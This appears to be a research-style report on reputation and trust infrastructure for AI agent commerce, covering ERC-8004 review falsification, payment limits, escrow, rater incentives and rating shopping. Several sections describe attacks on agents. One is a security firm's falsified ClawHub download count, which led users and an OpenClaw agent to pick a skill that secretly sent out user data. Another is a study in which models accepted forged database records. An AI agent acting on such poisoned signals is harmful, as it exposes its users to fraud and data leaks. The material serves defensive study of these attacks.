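| ERC-8107 | Gatekeepers and endorsers | ENS names and the endorsement registry |
| ARD | Publishers and search services | The description format |
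| AGNTCY | Registries that hold copies | The search index and part of the signing system |
| NANDA | Registries and issuers of claims | The index |
| MCP Registry | Mirrors and saved copies | The central list |
| Agent URIs | Trust roots | DNS, certificates and the lookup network |

The owner of the registries' code still has some of the power that the design was supposed to take away from a central operator. *ERC-8004 Upgradeable Implementation*, a guide to the contracts, explains that their owner can replace the code without changing their address, and advises operators to require several keys or a waiting period. Mantlescan, a site for inspecting the Mantle blockchain, shows that the Identity Registry there can be replaced in this way. Quicknode describes an agent's identity record as permanent and impossible to censor. Old records would survive a replacement in the blockchain's history,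 but an agent that queried the registry would get whatever answer the new code gave.

One response is to let anyone set up a registry. Ethereum's *Minimal Agent Registry*, a rival proposal, does this so that people can publish curated lists, such as one of agents that look for security flaws. Developers in *ERC-8004 in production*, another forum discussion, asked for ERC-8004 to recognise separate registries too, but questioned whether the benefits would justify the extra work for indexing services. Splitting the records also creates demand for a way to reconnect them. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes a single "canonical identity layer" to link an agent's registrations on different blockchains, but that layer would itself be a shared point of failure.

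The default scorer could become a gatekeeper. Quicknode's explorer uses its own formula to combine feedback, validation, resistance to fake reviewers and reliability into one score. An agent can calculate its own score instead, but using Quicknode's is much easier. Agent Veil Protocol, which sells a competing score, warns that if one company controls the scoring, "we've just traded one gatekeeper for another".

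The number of scorers matters less than how many agents use each one. Suppose five scorers serve 10,000 purchasing agents, and each scorer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong about the valve supplier. If each serves 2,000 agents, the standard deviation of the number of agents misled is about 445. If one serves 8,000 and the others serve 500 each, the standard deviation rises to about 800, not far below the 995 for a single scorer. The five scorers then spread the risk only about as well as one and a half equal ones would.

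Search indexes could concentrate in the same way. ARD allows any number of search services, but a large one can collect more descriptions and learn from more queries. The web is also open to any search engine, but most people use one of a few. A supplier that the leading service left out would still have its description on its own domain, but few purchasing agents would find it.

Client software may be the hardest layer to diversify because its developers choose the default settings for all its users. The few clients that fetch the MCP Registry's list pass it on to millions of people. If the most popular client selected one registry and one scorer by default, most of its users would probably keep both.

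## The case for relying less on ratings

Even when agents can choose among many raters, most may use the same one, and any rater will sometimes be wrong. Exposure limits reduce the damage from a wrong rating. An agent can also rely less on ratings by checking the purchase itself, such as whether the valves it ordered arrived and hold pressure.

Limiting how much an agent may risk caps its loss whatever made the rating wrong, even if the agent never detects the error. If the purchasing agent may risk no more than $500 on a new supplier, it loses at most $500 whether the score of 93 came from fake reviews, a bribed rater, a spoofed endpoint or an honest mistake.

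But limiting how much each agent can risk does not limit their combined losses. If 10,000 agents each trust the same fraudulent supplier with $500, they can still lose $5 million.

### Small orders and private records

The simplest precaution is to start small. The purchasing agent could order $50 worth of valves, test them, and double the next order each time they pass. It would never risk more than the current order. But if delivery and testing take two weeks per order, it couldn't place an order of $500 or more for eight weeks.

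A fraudster can also deliver the small orders honestly and cheat on a large one. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk work. The paper distinguishes reputation, an agent's public history, from trust, a private threshold each client sets for a particular task. Four good small orders might justify placing another small order, but not ordering valves for a chemical plant.

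The purchasing agent can also keep its own records of deliveries and faults. Strangers cannot add false reviews to them, and a mistake in them misleads only one company. Such records could cover a large share of payments. *AgentValve* analysed a sample of Ethereum transfers and found that 87% went to a recipient the payer had paid before, although cryptocurrency transfers may be a poor guide to orders for goods.

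Relying only on private records would waste information. If a dishonest supplier took a $50 trial order from each of 10,000 agents that never shared their records, it would collect $500,000. A shared rating could warn most of them after the first few complaints.

### Escrow

Escrow lets a buyer commit money without handing it to the seller. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a payment standard for agents built on escrow. The buyer and seller sign an agreement on the price, deadline and criteria for success. The buyer pays the fee into escrow, the seller delivers, and an evaluator decides whether the seller gets the fee or the buyer gets a refund.

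This is enough when only the fee is at risk. If the agent has to handle the client's money first, the money may be gone before anyone can check the result. For these jobs the standard adds an underwriter, a company that covers the loss for a price. In one example, a customer asks an agent to convert $10 to Canadian dollars for a $2 fee. The fee stays in escrow, the underwriter charges $0.20 to cover the $10, and the agent deposits $1 as security. If the agent loses the money in a way the policy covers, the underwriter repays it up to an agreed limit. The underwriter still has to judge how likely the agent is to fail, so a wrong rating can cause a loss. But the covered loss falls on the underwriter, which chose to take the risk.

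Escrow also creates a new party to trust. *SoK* (2026), a review of security in agent commerce, lists four ways to corrupt the evaluator. A seller could bribe it, secretly run it, register many fake evaluators so that one of them gets the job, or slip in its own evaluator while the blockchain is processing the assignment. *TessPay* (2026) proposes releasing the money only when cryptographic evidence shows that the agent carried out the task as agreed. This suits software better than physical goods such as valves, because a courier's record can show that a box arrived, but somebody still has to inspect what is in it.

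Some agents already use escrow. Under the Agent Commerce Protocol, from the company Virtuals, buyers pay into a program on a blockchain that later pays the seller. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found that every job on the protocol settles through one shared escrow program, so a flaw in that program could put all its users' money at risk.

### AgentValve: trust as a limited amount

*AgentValve* describes a protocol that is also meant to limit the total loss. It treats trust as a finite capacity, measured in money, that one agent extends to another after satisfactory purchases. Suppose the manufacturer has bought $1,000 worth of goods from a toolmaker, the toolmaker $800 worth from a foundry, and the foundry $600 worth from the valve supplier. The manufacturer can then pay the supplier, which it has never dealt with, up to $600 along this path.

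If it orders $500 worth of valves, the supplier receives the money immediately, and the protocol reserves $500 of capacity on all three links. No other payment can use that capacity until the manufacturer reports on the order:

- After a good report, the protocol releases the $500 on every link and creates a new direct link worth $500 from the manufacturer to the supplier.
- After a neutral report, or none by the deadline, it releases the $500 and changes nothing else.
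- After a bad report, it permanently removes the $500 from every link, so less money can reach the supplier by that route.

Every path from an honest agent to a dishonest one must cross a link from the honest group to the dishonest group, so the most that honest agents can have at risk at any moment is the total capacity of these links. In the paper's example, two such links have a capacity of 10 each, which limits the exposure to 20. The limit stays at 20 no matter how many Sybil identities (false identities under one party's control) the fraudster creates, even if the links between them have a capacity of 1,000 each.

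Limiting the capacity of links reduces the loss when 10,000 agents make the same mistake. If the links leading to a fraudulent valve supplier had a total capacity of $20,000, the agents could have no more than 40 orders of $500 open at once, putting $20,000 at risk instead of $5 million. An honest supplier would face the same limit on its sales.

The paper tests the limit by adding up to 10,000 Sybil identities behind a fixed set of crossing links. It compares AgentValve with two policies that allow larger payments as positive reviews accumulate, which is risky when a fake ERC-8004 review costs a few cents or less. With 10,000 identities, the two review-based policies allowed 10,000 times the original exposure, while AgentValve's exposure did not change. The test confirms that the software follows the mathematical proof, but it does not show how much capacity honest agents would extend to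 fraudsters in practice.

A payment over a single direct link costs about $0.04 to $0.21 on Ethereum, roughly three times the cost of an ordinary token transfer. A path of eight links costs about $0.11 to $0.56, and reporting on the order costs extra. These fees hardly matter for a $500 order, but they rule out payments of a cent or less, such as those t54 handles.

A more serious drawback is that the limit also blocks honest payments. The paper tests 100 payments on a trust network built from about six months of Ethereum transactions, with 1,055 agents and a median link worth about $12. No payment was larger than the median link, yet only 50 went through even under the loosest settings. Of the rest, 44 were too large for the network to carry by any route, and six failed because of caps on the length and number of paths. On a much denser simulated network of 8,192 agents, all the payments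 succeeded under the same settings. AgentValve would therefore work best in a mature market, where buyers already have many connections, and worst in a new one.

New suppliers can't be paid until they have an incoming link. The protocol relies on starting nodes called TrustRoots, and a new supplier can buy a link from one of them for a non-refundable fee equal to the link's capacity. A fraudster would therefore pay $500 to put another $500 at risk, but an honest valve supplier would also have to give up $500 before it could accept its first $500 order.

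The limit caps losses at any one moment but not over time. A supplier that honestly delivers $8,000 worth of valves earns a direct link of $8,000, and can then take an order of that size and disappear. If a buyer notices a fault only after the reporting deadline, the protocol has already released the capacity, and the supplier can cheat again.

Dishonest buyers can also do damage by filing false bad reports, which can destroy capacity between honest agents. In the worst case, with paths of up to 16 links, an attacker destroyed $15 of capacity for every $1 it had paid to honest agents. A buyer can tie up capacity by withholding its report until the deadline and then reserving the same path again.

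AgentValve also keeps some shared dependencies. Its proof assumes that every TrustRoot is honest and that the blockchain is secure. Anyone can search for payment paths, but a single program on the blockchain approves them all, so a bug in that program could affect every user.

### Testing for confident mistakes

A payment limit reduces the loss from a bad purchase but does not help an agent choose a better supplier. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* proposes ways to get better evidence before buying, and focuses mainly on agents that are incompetent but not dishonest. In its example, a planning agent hires another agent to summarise the indemnity clauses in a contract. The hired agent runs on a cheaper model that loses track of which party indemnifies which, so its summary is fluent and confident but wrong. A second opinion may not help, because agents with similar training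 data tend to make the same mistakes.

The title refers to the economist George Akerlof's 1970 argument about markets where buyers cannot judge quality. Buyers pay only an average price, so good sellers earn too little and leave, which lowers the average further. The paper proposes a "Trust Layer" on top of MCP and A2A to prevent this among agents.

Each agent would publish a descriptor, a measured claim backed by evidence. For example, an agent might report that it summarises indemnity clauses with 91% reliability on a named test, that it does worse on long documents, and that the result applies to version 3.2. The buyer could check this by sending a task whose answer it knows. It could also accept a signed report from an outside tester, who would publish enough detail for others to repeat the test. Claims would expire, perhaps after 30 days. A new version of the agent would cancel the old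 evidence and require new tests, a safeguard the paper calls drift detection. If a provider concealed a new version, only fresh tests or bad results would reveal it.

Buyers would also compare each tester's reports with their own results and give less weight to testers that were too generous. If a tester turned out to be corrupt, buyers could fall back on their own tests, though these would be slower and more expensive. This would make the tester less critical than a rater that agents cannot do without.

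In the paper's central condition, *g* is what a poor agent gains by passing as a good one, and *c* is the extra cost of keeping up the pretence, including failed tests and lost future business. If good agents can prove their quality at no cost, good and poor agents can be told apart when *c* > *g*.

The paper reports no experiments on real agents, only a simulation, averaged over 24 runs, in which good agents succeed 92% of the time and poor ones 55%. Without the Trust Layer, almost every provider stopped investing in quality, and buyers' success rate fell to 55%. When *c* was 1.5 times *g*, 58% of providers invested, and buyers could identify them, which brought their success rate close to 92%. The change came exactly at *c* = *g*, as the theory predicts, but the simulation doesn't test the theory's assumptions because it uses the same ones.

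In a chain of five agents, each depending on the one before, the success rate was about 5% without the Trust Layer and more than 80% with it. Part of this difference arises because only the chain with the Trust Layer had an extra check at each step that catches half of all errors. Without those checks, a chain of five agents that are each right 92% of the time would succeed about 66% of the time.

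Buyers would also need to run more tests than the paper suggests. It estimates at most one test task for each new combination of provider and task, but the simulation's poor agents would pass a single test 55% of the time. With ten tests and a pass mark of eight, about 10% of poor agents and 96% of good ones would pass. Buyers cannot test some work this way, because nobody knows the right answer in advance.

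### Proving particular claims

A buyer can sometimes check a supplier's claim directly. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, argue that trading platforms should let agents verify stock, prices and certificates through an independent channel. Small errors add up over a long transaction. If each of a purchase's six steps goes right 90% of the time, the whole succeeds only 53% of the time.

Other claims depend on confidential records. The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), a new research centre led partly from the University of Cambridge, is working on ways for a supplier to prove such claims without revealing the records. It plans to do this with a cryptographic method called zero-knowledge proofs.

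Kleppmann (2026), in *Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)*, gives the example of low-carbon steel. Analysing a sample of the steel cannot show how much carbon went into producing the hydrogen and electricity used to make it. But the steelmaker could prove that its bank records are genuine and link each payment to a digital invoice. The proof could then show that it bought plenty of green hydrogen and renewable electricity and no coke, the coal-based fuel that blast furnaces burn. The steelmaker would also have to prove that it was not reselling another company's steel.

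CCTI's stated aim is to verify claims "without trusted intermediaries", but this example still relies on some. The buyer has to trust the bank's website certificate and the sources of any sensor readings or inspection certificates used in the proof. The bank records must also be complete, because a steelmaker could buy coke through a second account. The proof is still better than the steelmaker's word, since a bank has little reason to lie about steel. But if many suppliers' proofs depended on the same bank or certificate authority, one break-in there could undermine all of them.

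This work has only just begun. CCTI started with £2.4 million from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. In an earlier paper, Kleppmann and a doctoral student showed how a data centre could prove the carbon emissions from each customer's computing, though they counted only emissions from electricity. CCTI plans to use prototypes based on language models to measure how much proofs help agents reach agreements when they do not trust each other. ARIA's *Funded projects* also lists research on "self-proving" models, which would learn to give a checkable proof with each answer.

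### Harm beyond the price

Some purchases can cause losses far greater than their price. A faulty $500 valve could cause an accident at a chemical plant, and neither escrow nor a payment limit would prevent it. Hua and colleagues make a similar point about agents that need access to a client's code, passwords or data. The agent might corrupt, leak or misuse them, and the client can hardly cap the loss in advance.

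For these jobs, the client can limit access instead of money, for instance by letting a new agent work on a copy of the code. That protects the original from damage but does not stop the agent from leaking the copy. If the agent must see secret information to do the work, the client has to decide beforehand whether to trust the agent, and a rating may be part of the evidence.

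## Can ratings be made too costly to falsify?

A rating protects the agents that rely on it only if faking it costs more than the fraud brings in. Sharing a rating makes this harder, because a fraudster pays for the fake once and can then cheat everyone who consults it. A dishonest valve supplier would lose money by paying $600 for a fake score to win a single $500 order, but if the same score would win a $500 order from each of 10,000 purchasing agents, the supplier could pay almost $5 million for it and still profit.

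Posting a rating currently costs far too little to prevent falsification. The most detailed evidence comes from ERC-8004, where anyone can read the reviews and work out what each one cost to post.

### Four conditions for a usable score

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* collected every registration and review on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the standard's launch to 13 May 2026, along with the files they linked to and the fees that reviewers paid. It set four conditions that an agent's average score must meet before anyone can rely on it:

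- The ratings in the average measure the same thing on the same scale.
- A dishonest minority cannot move the average wherever it likes.
- Each rating comes from a real transaction that others can verify.
- Moving the score costs more than a fraudster could gain by it.

The study concluded that the registry meets none of them. Its values do not share a scale. On Base, 764 values were above 100, and 730 of those were revenue figures. An agent that averaged all the values would treat $1,600 of revenue as a rating of 1,600.

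An earlier revision of *ERC-8004* limited scores to between 0 and 100. ChaosChain's *ERC-8004 Trustless Agents Reference Implementation* explains that the January 2026 version replaced them with positive or negative numbers of almost any size, so that reviewers could also record a trading loss of 3.2% or revenue of $560. This flexibility also enabled the simplest attack.

Almost no reviews came with evidence of a real transaction. On each chain, at least 98.7% of reviews cited neither a payment nor a task. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent the type of digital-dollar payment that agents commonly use. That figure would miss customers who paid in some other way, but it counts payments to anyone, not just to the agent under review.

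### How few reviews it takes

Suppose the valve supplier has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, and someone wants to move the mean to *t*. One more rating of *v* makes the mean (*nm* + *v*)/(*n* + 1). Setting this equal to *t* gives:

*v* = (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*

If the supplier has four ratings with a mean of 85, a single rating of 110 raises the mean to 90. A longer honest record doesn't help much, because the attacker can enter a bigger number, and the registry accepts numbers up to 1 followed by 38 zeros. The most-reviewed agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring that mean to zero, so a competitor could ruin an honest agent's rating as cheaply as a fraudster could promote a bad agent.

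Capping ratings at 100 blocks this attack, but the attacker can add several top ratings instead. The number needed to reach the threshold *t* is:

*n*(*t* − *m*)/(100 − *t*), rounded up

With *n* = 4, *m* = 85 and *t* = 90, this comes to 20/10, so two extra ratings are enough. They raise the total from 340 to 540, for a mean of 90 over six ratings. A supplier with 400 ratings and the same starting mean would need 200 more, costing about $0.54 on Base or $11 on Ethereum.

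The researchers applied this formula to the ratings that appeared to use a scale of 0 to 100. On every chain, the median agent needed one more top rating to reach 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer. The median cost of reaching 90 is therefore the fee for one review, which is $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base.

A stricter threshold makes falsification only a little harder. At a threshold of 95, the supplier with four ratings would need eight more instead of two, but over 60% of agents in the study would still need no more than five. A fraudster can also avoid the formula by registering a new agent, since one rating of 100 gives a mean of 100.

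To compare these costs with the possible gains, the researchers looked at what agents on Base had earned. Among those with traceable payments, the median agent had received $0.70, about 259 times the cost of the attack, and the mean was $16.74. Past income is a poor guide to what a fraudster could take, because fraudsters fake scores to win larger orders than before. But the small sums mean that few people had much to lose yet, and the researchers did not try to establish whether manipulation had cost anyone money.

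### Who writes the reviews

A blockchain address usually needs some of the chain's own currency to pay fees, so someone has to send it money before it can post a review. The researchers traced each reviewer's first funding and flagged reviewers whose money led back to the same account.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of feedback they wrote | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
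| Rated agents they reviewed | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback without them | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Reviewers who got their first funds from the same account are not necessarily controlled by one person. A cryptocurrency exchange sends many unrelated customers their first money, and a platform may cover the first fees of everyone who joins. The study removed some of these cases by excluding smart contracts as first funders, but exchanges often pay out from ordinary accounts. The method can also miss fraud, because a careful operator could fund each fake reviewer from a different source. The true share of fake reviewers could therefore be lower or higher than the table suggests.

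The behaviour of the largest groups is hard to explain innocently. One account on BNB Smart Chain funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 reviews of 312 agents, roughly three quarters of all the feedback on that chain, and 73% of these reviews gave a score of exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 addresses through a contract. Each address gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction.

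Coordinated reviews don't always raise scores, though. A recalculation for agents with both flagged and unflagged feedback showed that flagged reviews had lowered the median score on BNB Smart Chain by 9 points. Some of this activity may therefore be automated testing, or an attempt to fill an empty marketplace, rather than fraud. The pattern on Ethereum looks more suspicious. Flagged reviewers had rated 81% of the reviewed agents that had a valid file and a declared service, which are the agents a buyer is most likely to consider. Where other feedback existed, the flagged reviews had raised the median score by about 16 points.

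### What the standard promised

Defenders of ERC-8004 can reply that it never offered the raw average as a trust signal, and the study accepts this. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)*, a proposal for more private reviews, notes that ERC-8004 makes callers choose which reviewers to count because unfiltered results are vulnerable to fake reviewers. CryptoSlate, a trade news site, adds that the design assumes people will try to cheat.

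The reply is fair to the standard, but it doesn't help a purchasing agent much. If the agent already knows a few honest reviewers, filtering works very well, because 10,000 fake reviews cannot affect an average that counts only the trusted ones. But those reviewers have probably never bought from the supplier it is considering. OB-David found that, by 9 June, 95% of agents on Ethereum had no reviewers, and most of the others had one. If the purchasing agent instead accepts any reviewer that the funding test does not flag, only 13% of the rated agents on Base keep any feedback.

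Filtering also reduces reviewers' privacy. *ACTA* points out that anyone can link all the reviews of an agent posted from one address. A company that wants others to trust its reviews has to build a public record under one identity, and competitors can study that record to learn whom it buys from and how often.

### The ClawHub download counter

Some trust signals, such as download counts, do not depend on anyone's opinion. ClawHub is a public registry of "skills", packages of instructions and code that add abilities to OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. It ranks skills partly by how often people have downloaded them. Security researchers at Silverfort found that they could set this number as high as they wanted (*Hijacking trust*).

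ClawHub limited how many requests one user could make and counted repeated downloads of a skill only once an hour. But a programming mistake had left an internal function open to the public, and that function could raise the download count without any of these checks.

The researchers published a skill for managing Outlook email and calendars. It contained a hidden but harmless routine that sent them each user's name and network domain. They then raised the skill's download count until it ranked first in its category. Over the next six days, users in more than 50 cities, including some at publicly traded companies, ran the skill about 3,900 times, though the number of users was probably smaller. When the researchers asked their own OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for email and calendar tasks, it picked theirs and explained that the skill had the highest score.

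Silverfort reported the flaw on 16 March 2026, and OpenClaw's developers deployed a fix in under 24 hours. Silverfort uses the episode to promote its own scanning plugin, but the demonstration is strong evidence because real users installed the skill. It shows that a falsified number changes what people and agents do, which the ERC-8004 data cannot show. The fix blocked this way of falsifying the count, but even an accurate count measures popularity rather than safety.

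### Agents that believe false records

An agent might notice that something is wrong with the information it receives. *Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens, using a database of about 42 million entries that describes a large body of software. The database is not a reputation service, but the situation is similar because the agent asks an outside source a question and has to decide whether to believe the answer.

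In the main experiment, false entries described a safety check that did not exist in the software. The researchers asked nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google whether a security weakness had been dealt with, and let each model look up the answer. Each model had 30 trials. One trial timed out, and the models accepted the false record in the other 269. Six of the answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 came with reservations. If those do not count as acceptance, its rate falls to 80%, and the other eight models stay at 100%.

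Acceptance depended heavily on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked three of the models for a general analysis of the software's security, acceptance fell to 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 7% for GPT-5-mini and 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models tended to hedge when nobody pressed them for a verdict, so these lower rates don't mean that they had detected the forgery. A purchasing agent cannot hedge, because it has to either place the order or not, so the direct question is closer to its situation.

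The quality of the forgery mattered too. The three models never accepted crude fakes with suspicious names, accepted somewhat better ones in 15% to 32% of trials, and accepted competent ones every time. They also mostly rejected false entries that recommended obviously dangerous code, whatever the database said about it. A reputation score gives an agent much less to check, because a false 93 looks exactly like a true one.

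Instructing the models to verify all outside data had no measurable effect. A general request to reconsider the evidence made them doubt true records as often as false ones. They caught nearly all the forgeries when asked whether an attacker might have planted a specific entry, but a real user would rarely know which entry to ask about.

A second source worked better. When three of the models could also search the software itself, which did not contain the safety check, two of them never accepted the false record, and GPT-5-mini accepted it in two of eight valid trials. Each model had only ten trials, and even zero acceptances in ten is compatible with a true rate of about 30%. The second source also had to contradict the first outright. In a separate test, where other records did not mention the safety check, a model dismissed the omission because not every change gets recorded.

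Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues did not test people on the same task, so their results do not show that AI agents are more gullible than human analysts. They also used models that are no longer the newest, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. But better reasoning alone may not solve the problem, since the models reasoned sensibly from the information in the database.

### Limiting who can write

The easiest remedy is to stop strangers from changing the data. In the database that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues studied, agents shared a login that could write as well as read. Making the login read-only would close that route completely, and often takes only one settings change. False entries could still come from the software that fills the database or from a dishonest administrator. Restricting access would also have protected ClawHub's counter, which the public was never supposed to control.

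An open review system can't use this remedy as easily, because it exists to let strangers write reviews. When ERC-8004 still required the rated agent to authorise each reviewer, contributors to the *ERC-8004* discussion thread argued that the rule discouraged feedback without stopping fake identities. A fraudster would authorise its own fake customers. Having an outside body approve reviewers would make fakes harder to create, but that body would be the kind of gatekeeper the standard was meant to avoid.

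### Medians

To control a median instead of a mean, an attacker has to supply about half of all the ratings. The effect on cost is easy to work out for the study's most-reviewed agent, with its 1,552 ratings and mean of 99.9. Suppose a competitor wants to push its score below 90, nearly all of its existing ratings are above that level, and each review costs what it does on Base:

| How the score is calculated | False reviews needed | Cost |
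|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 1 | $0.0027 |
| Mean of ratings limited to 0–100 | 171 | $0.46 |
| Median | about 1,550 | about $4 |

Using the median makes the attack about 1,500 times more expensive, but it still costs only a few dollars. For an agent with four ratings, four or five false reviews would usually be enough. Scores that reward a long record are also cheap to falsify. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* halves the score of an agent with one review and gives full weight only to agents with at least 1,024 reviews, but faking that many would cost about $2.76 on Base.

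A limit on each reviewer's influence forces an attacker to use many addresses instead of one. But addresses are free to create, and the operator with 80 of them had evidently automated the work. Better ways of calculating ratings are worth using because they take almost no effort to add, but they cannot make up for reviews being so easy to produce.

### Proof of payment

Requiring reviewers to prove they bought something should make false ratings more expensive, but ERC-8004's registry does not check the proofs of payment that reviewers can attach. On Base, reviewers claimed to have such proof for 770 reviews. Flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of these, the same proportion as among reviews with no evidence.

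*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends that the registry check each payment itself. This is difficult when payments go through a shared escrow program. Of the 669 reviews on Base that cited a traceable payment code, 668 pointed to the Agent Commerce Protocol's shared escrow program. The blockchain shows that money went into escrow, but the deposit does not identify the job or the agent it was for.

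Even a verified payment doesn't prove that the buyer and seller are different people. AgentBond, one of several projects promoted in the *ERC-8004* thread, computes reputation from completed escrow jobs and past penalties. Its developers say "You can't fake this" because every data point is a blockchain transaction. But a fraudster can hire their own agent, pay it, and get the money back, losing only what goes to others, such as transaction fees or the escrow service's commission.

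That commission could matter more than the proof. Suppose the escrow service keeps 2% of each sale and reviews count in proportion to the amount spent. Faking a record of 100 orders at $500 each would then cost $1,000, compared with $0.27 for 100 reviews on Base today. That would deter someone hoping to steal one $500 order, but not someone who could collect from hundreds of buyers at once.

### Weighting reviewers

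A scorer can also give more weight to reviewers it has reason to believe. The study recommends grouping reviewers by the source of their money or by a verified identity, then limiting each group's influence. Under this rule, the 20 reviewers who wrote most of the feedback on BNB Smart Chain would count as one.

Once fraudsters know the rule, they will pay for separate funding, so the published detection rates probably overstate how well this would work over time. Verified identities are harder to multiply, but requiring them excludes honest reviewers who cannot or will not identify themselves. Any strict filter also leaves many agents unrated. That may be appropriate when there is no good evidence about them, but it favours established suppliers over new ones.

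### Stakes

Stakes make fraud expensive after the event, because an agent or reviewer deposits money and loses it if a dispute goes against them. One contributor to the *ERC-8004* thread proposed that agents stake more to take on more valuable jobs, so that 10,000 fake agents would need 10,000 deposits. AgentBond would pay an agent's deposit to the client if two of three reviewers agreed that the agent was at fault.

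A deposit deters fraud only if the expected loss is greater than the gain. If a dishonest supplier can take $8,000 in prepaid orders and has an 80% chance of losing its deposit, the deposit must be more than $10,000. A shared score makes the possible gain much larger, because thousands of buyers may order before the first dispute is resolved. The deposit would have to grow with the total value of open orders, and honest suppliers would have to lock up the same amount.

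Somebody also has to judge the disputes. Software can do much of this for computing jobs. AgentChain, another project in the *ERC-8004* thread, lets a challenger narrow a disagreement to a single step and then checks that step, after a waiting period of 24 to 48 hours. No program can settle whether a valve leaked because of bad manufacturing or bad installation. Human judges can, but they are slow and open to bribery, and a false complaint could cost an honest supplier its deposit.

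### The price to beat

Together, these remedies could probably raise the cost of a false rating from less than a cent to hundreds or thousands of dollars. That would make ratings reasonable evidence for small purchases, but it would not protect a score that thousands of agents follow with no limit on their total exposure, because the gain from faking the score grows with every agent that relies on it. Limits such as those in *AgentValve* help by reducing what a false rating is worth.

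To settle the question, testers would need to compare the cost of getting a bad agent past a common threshold with what the agent could take before its score fell. If the cost stays higher, faking the rating does not pay. Silverfort's demonstration suggests how to measure both. With the operator's permission, testers could promote a harmless dummy agent in a live registry that had adopted the remedies, changing their methods as the defences responded. They would record what they spent and the value of the orders they received and then cancelled. They would also need to record what an honest newcomer has to spend to pass the same threshold, because a registry could make fraud unprofitable simply by making ratings too expensive for any newcomer to earn.

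## Does competition among raters prevent capture?

If proof of payment and similar remedies made fake reviews expensive, a dishonest valve supplier might find it cheaper to influence the rater. Competition among raters may not prevent this. Supporters of having many raters expect agents to leave a rater whose scores keep misleading them, but raters compete for the business of whoever pays them. In credit ratings that is usually the borrower, and few borrowers leave a rater for being too generous.

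### How payment influences a rating

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models this conflict of interest. A rater announces its fee, studies a bond and shows the issuer (the borrower selling the bond) its proposed rating. The issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. The rater therefore earns more today by rating generously, but loses future business if a bond it rated highly defaults.

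Suppose a rater of suppliers works the same way and charges $1,000. Its tests of the valve supplier point to a score of 80, but the supplier needs 90 to win orders. If the rater reports 80, the supplier leaves without paying. If it reports 93, it earns $1,000, but buyers may later trace bad valves to the score. In a simplified version of the model, the rater profits from inflating the score when *f* > *qR*, where *f* is the fee, *q* is the chance of exposure and *R* is the future profit it would lose if exposed. If *R* is $20,000, inflating the score is profitable whenever the chance of exposure is below 5%.

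The model predicts that raters will inflate ratings more in booms, when fewer bonds default and inflated ratings are less likely to be exposed. It also predicts that they will inflate ratings more for large or repeat customers, because they have more to lose by offending them. Bolton and colleagues cite a sample of subprime mortgage deals in which 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of the business. Raters of agents could also come to depend on a few customers, since a small share of wallets held most of the agents registered on Ethereum.

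Raters profit most from inflating ratings when buyers take them at face value. In the model, "sophisticated" investors allow for the rater's motives and "trusting" investors do not. A pension fund manager whose pay barely depends on returns has little reason to question a rating. A purchasing agent that pays whenever the score is at least 90 is a trusting buyer by design. If most buyers follow such a rule, a rater that inflates scores loses few of them until something goes badly wrong.

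A rater can come to favour its customers without a bribe or an explicit order. Froeba (2010), who had worked at Moody's, testified that analysts there once had a healthy but mostly theoretical fear of losing their jobs for missing a risk. Later, according to Froeba, they began to hear of colleagues who had lost their jobs for describing risks accurately. If a rater replaces its strict analysts with lenient ones, its ratings can rise even if every analyst sincerely believes the ratings they give.

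### Rating shopping with honest raters

Rating shopping, in which a supplier gets several ratings and publishes only the best, can make published ratings too high even if no rater lies. Suppose the valve supplier deserves a score of 85 and asks three independent raters to test it. Each rater makes random errors with a standard deviation of 5, so the scores might be 82, 86 and 91. The supplier pays to publish the 91, which passes the buyers' threshold of 90, and declines the other two. On average, the best of three such scores is 89.2, about four points too high.

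The table compares this supplier with a better one that deserves 95. The last column assumes that the two types are equally common.

| Score that buyers see | Supplier deserving 85 reaches 90 | Supplier deserving 95 reaches 90 | Share of approved suppliers that deserve 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater's score | 16% | 84% | 16% |
| Best of three scores | 40% | 99.6% | 29% |
| Average of all three | 4% | 96% | 4% |

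Three raters are much better than one if buyers see every score, but worse than one if the supplier chooses which score they see. Adding raters makes it easier for the supplier to shop for a high score. With ten raters to choose from, the supplier that deserves a score of 85 would reach the threshold 82% of the time.

Shopping also works better when raters find a product hard to judge. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, assumed honest raters and found that noisier ratings give issuers more scope to exploit naive investors. If the raters' errors in the valve example doubled to a standard deviation of 10, the best of three scores would average 93.5. Ratings of AI agents may be especially prone to this problem, because an agent's performance can vary with the task, the wording of a request and the software version.

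A careful buyer could treat a missing score as a bad sign, but only if it knows which raters tested the supplier. In credit markets, buyers often did not know this. Bolton and colleagues quote Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's Investors Service, as saying, "There is a lot of rating shopping that goes on". He added that market participants did not know which agencies had seen a deal without being hired to rate it.

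In the model, competition can do harm mainly because issuers shop for ratings. For many parameter values, investors and issuers together do better with one rater than with two, even though two ratings could give investors more information. When Bolton and colleagues extended the model to two periods, so that a rater's reputation depended on its own conduct, investors and issuers together did better with one rater for all values. The result depends on issuers being able to choose among ratings, and on some investors believing whatever they are shown.

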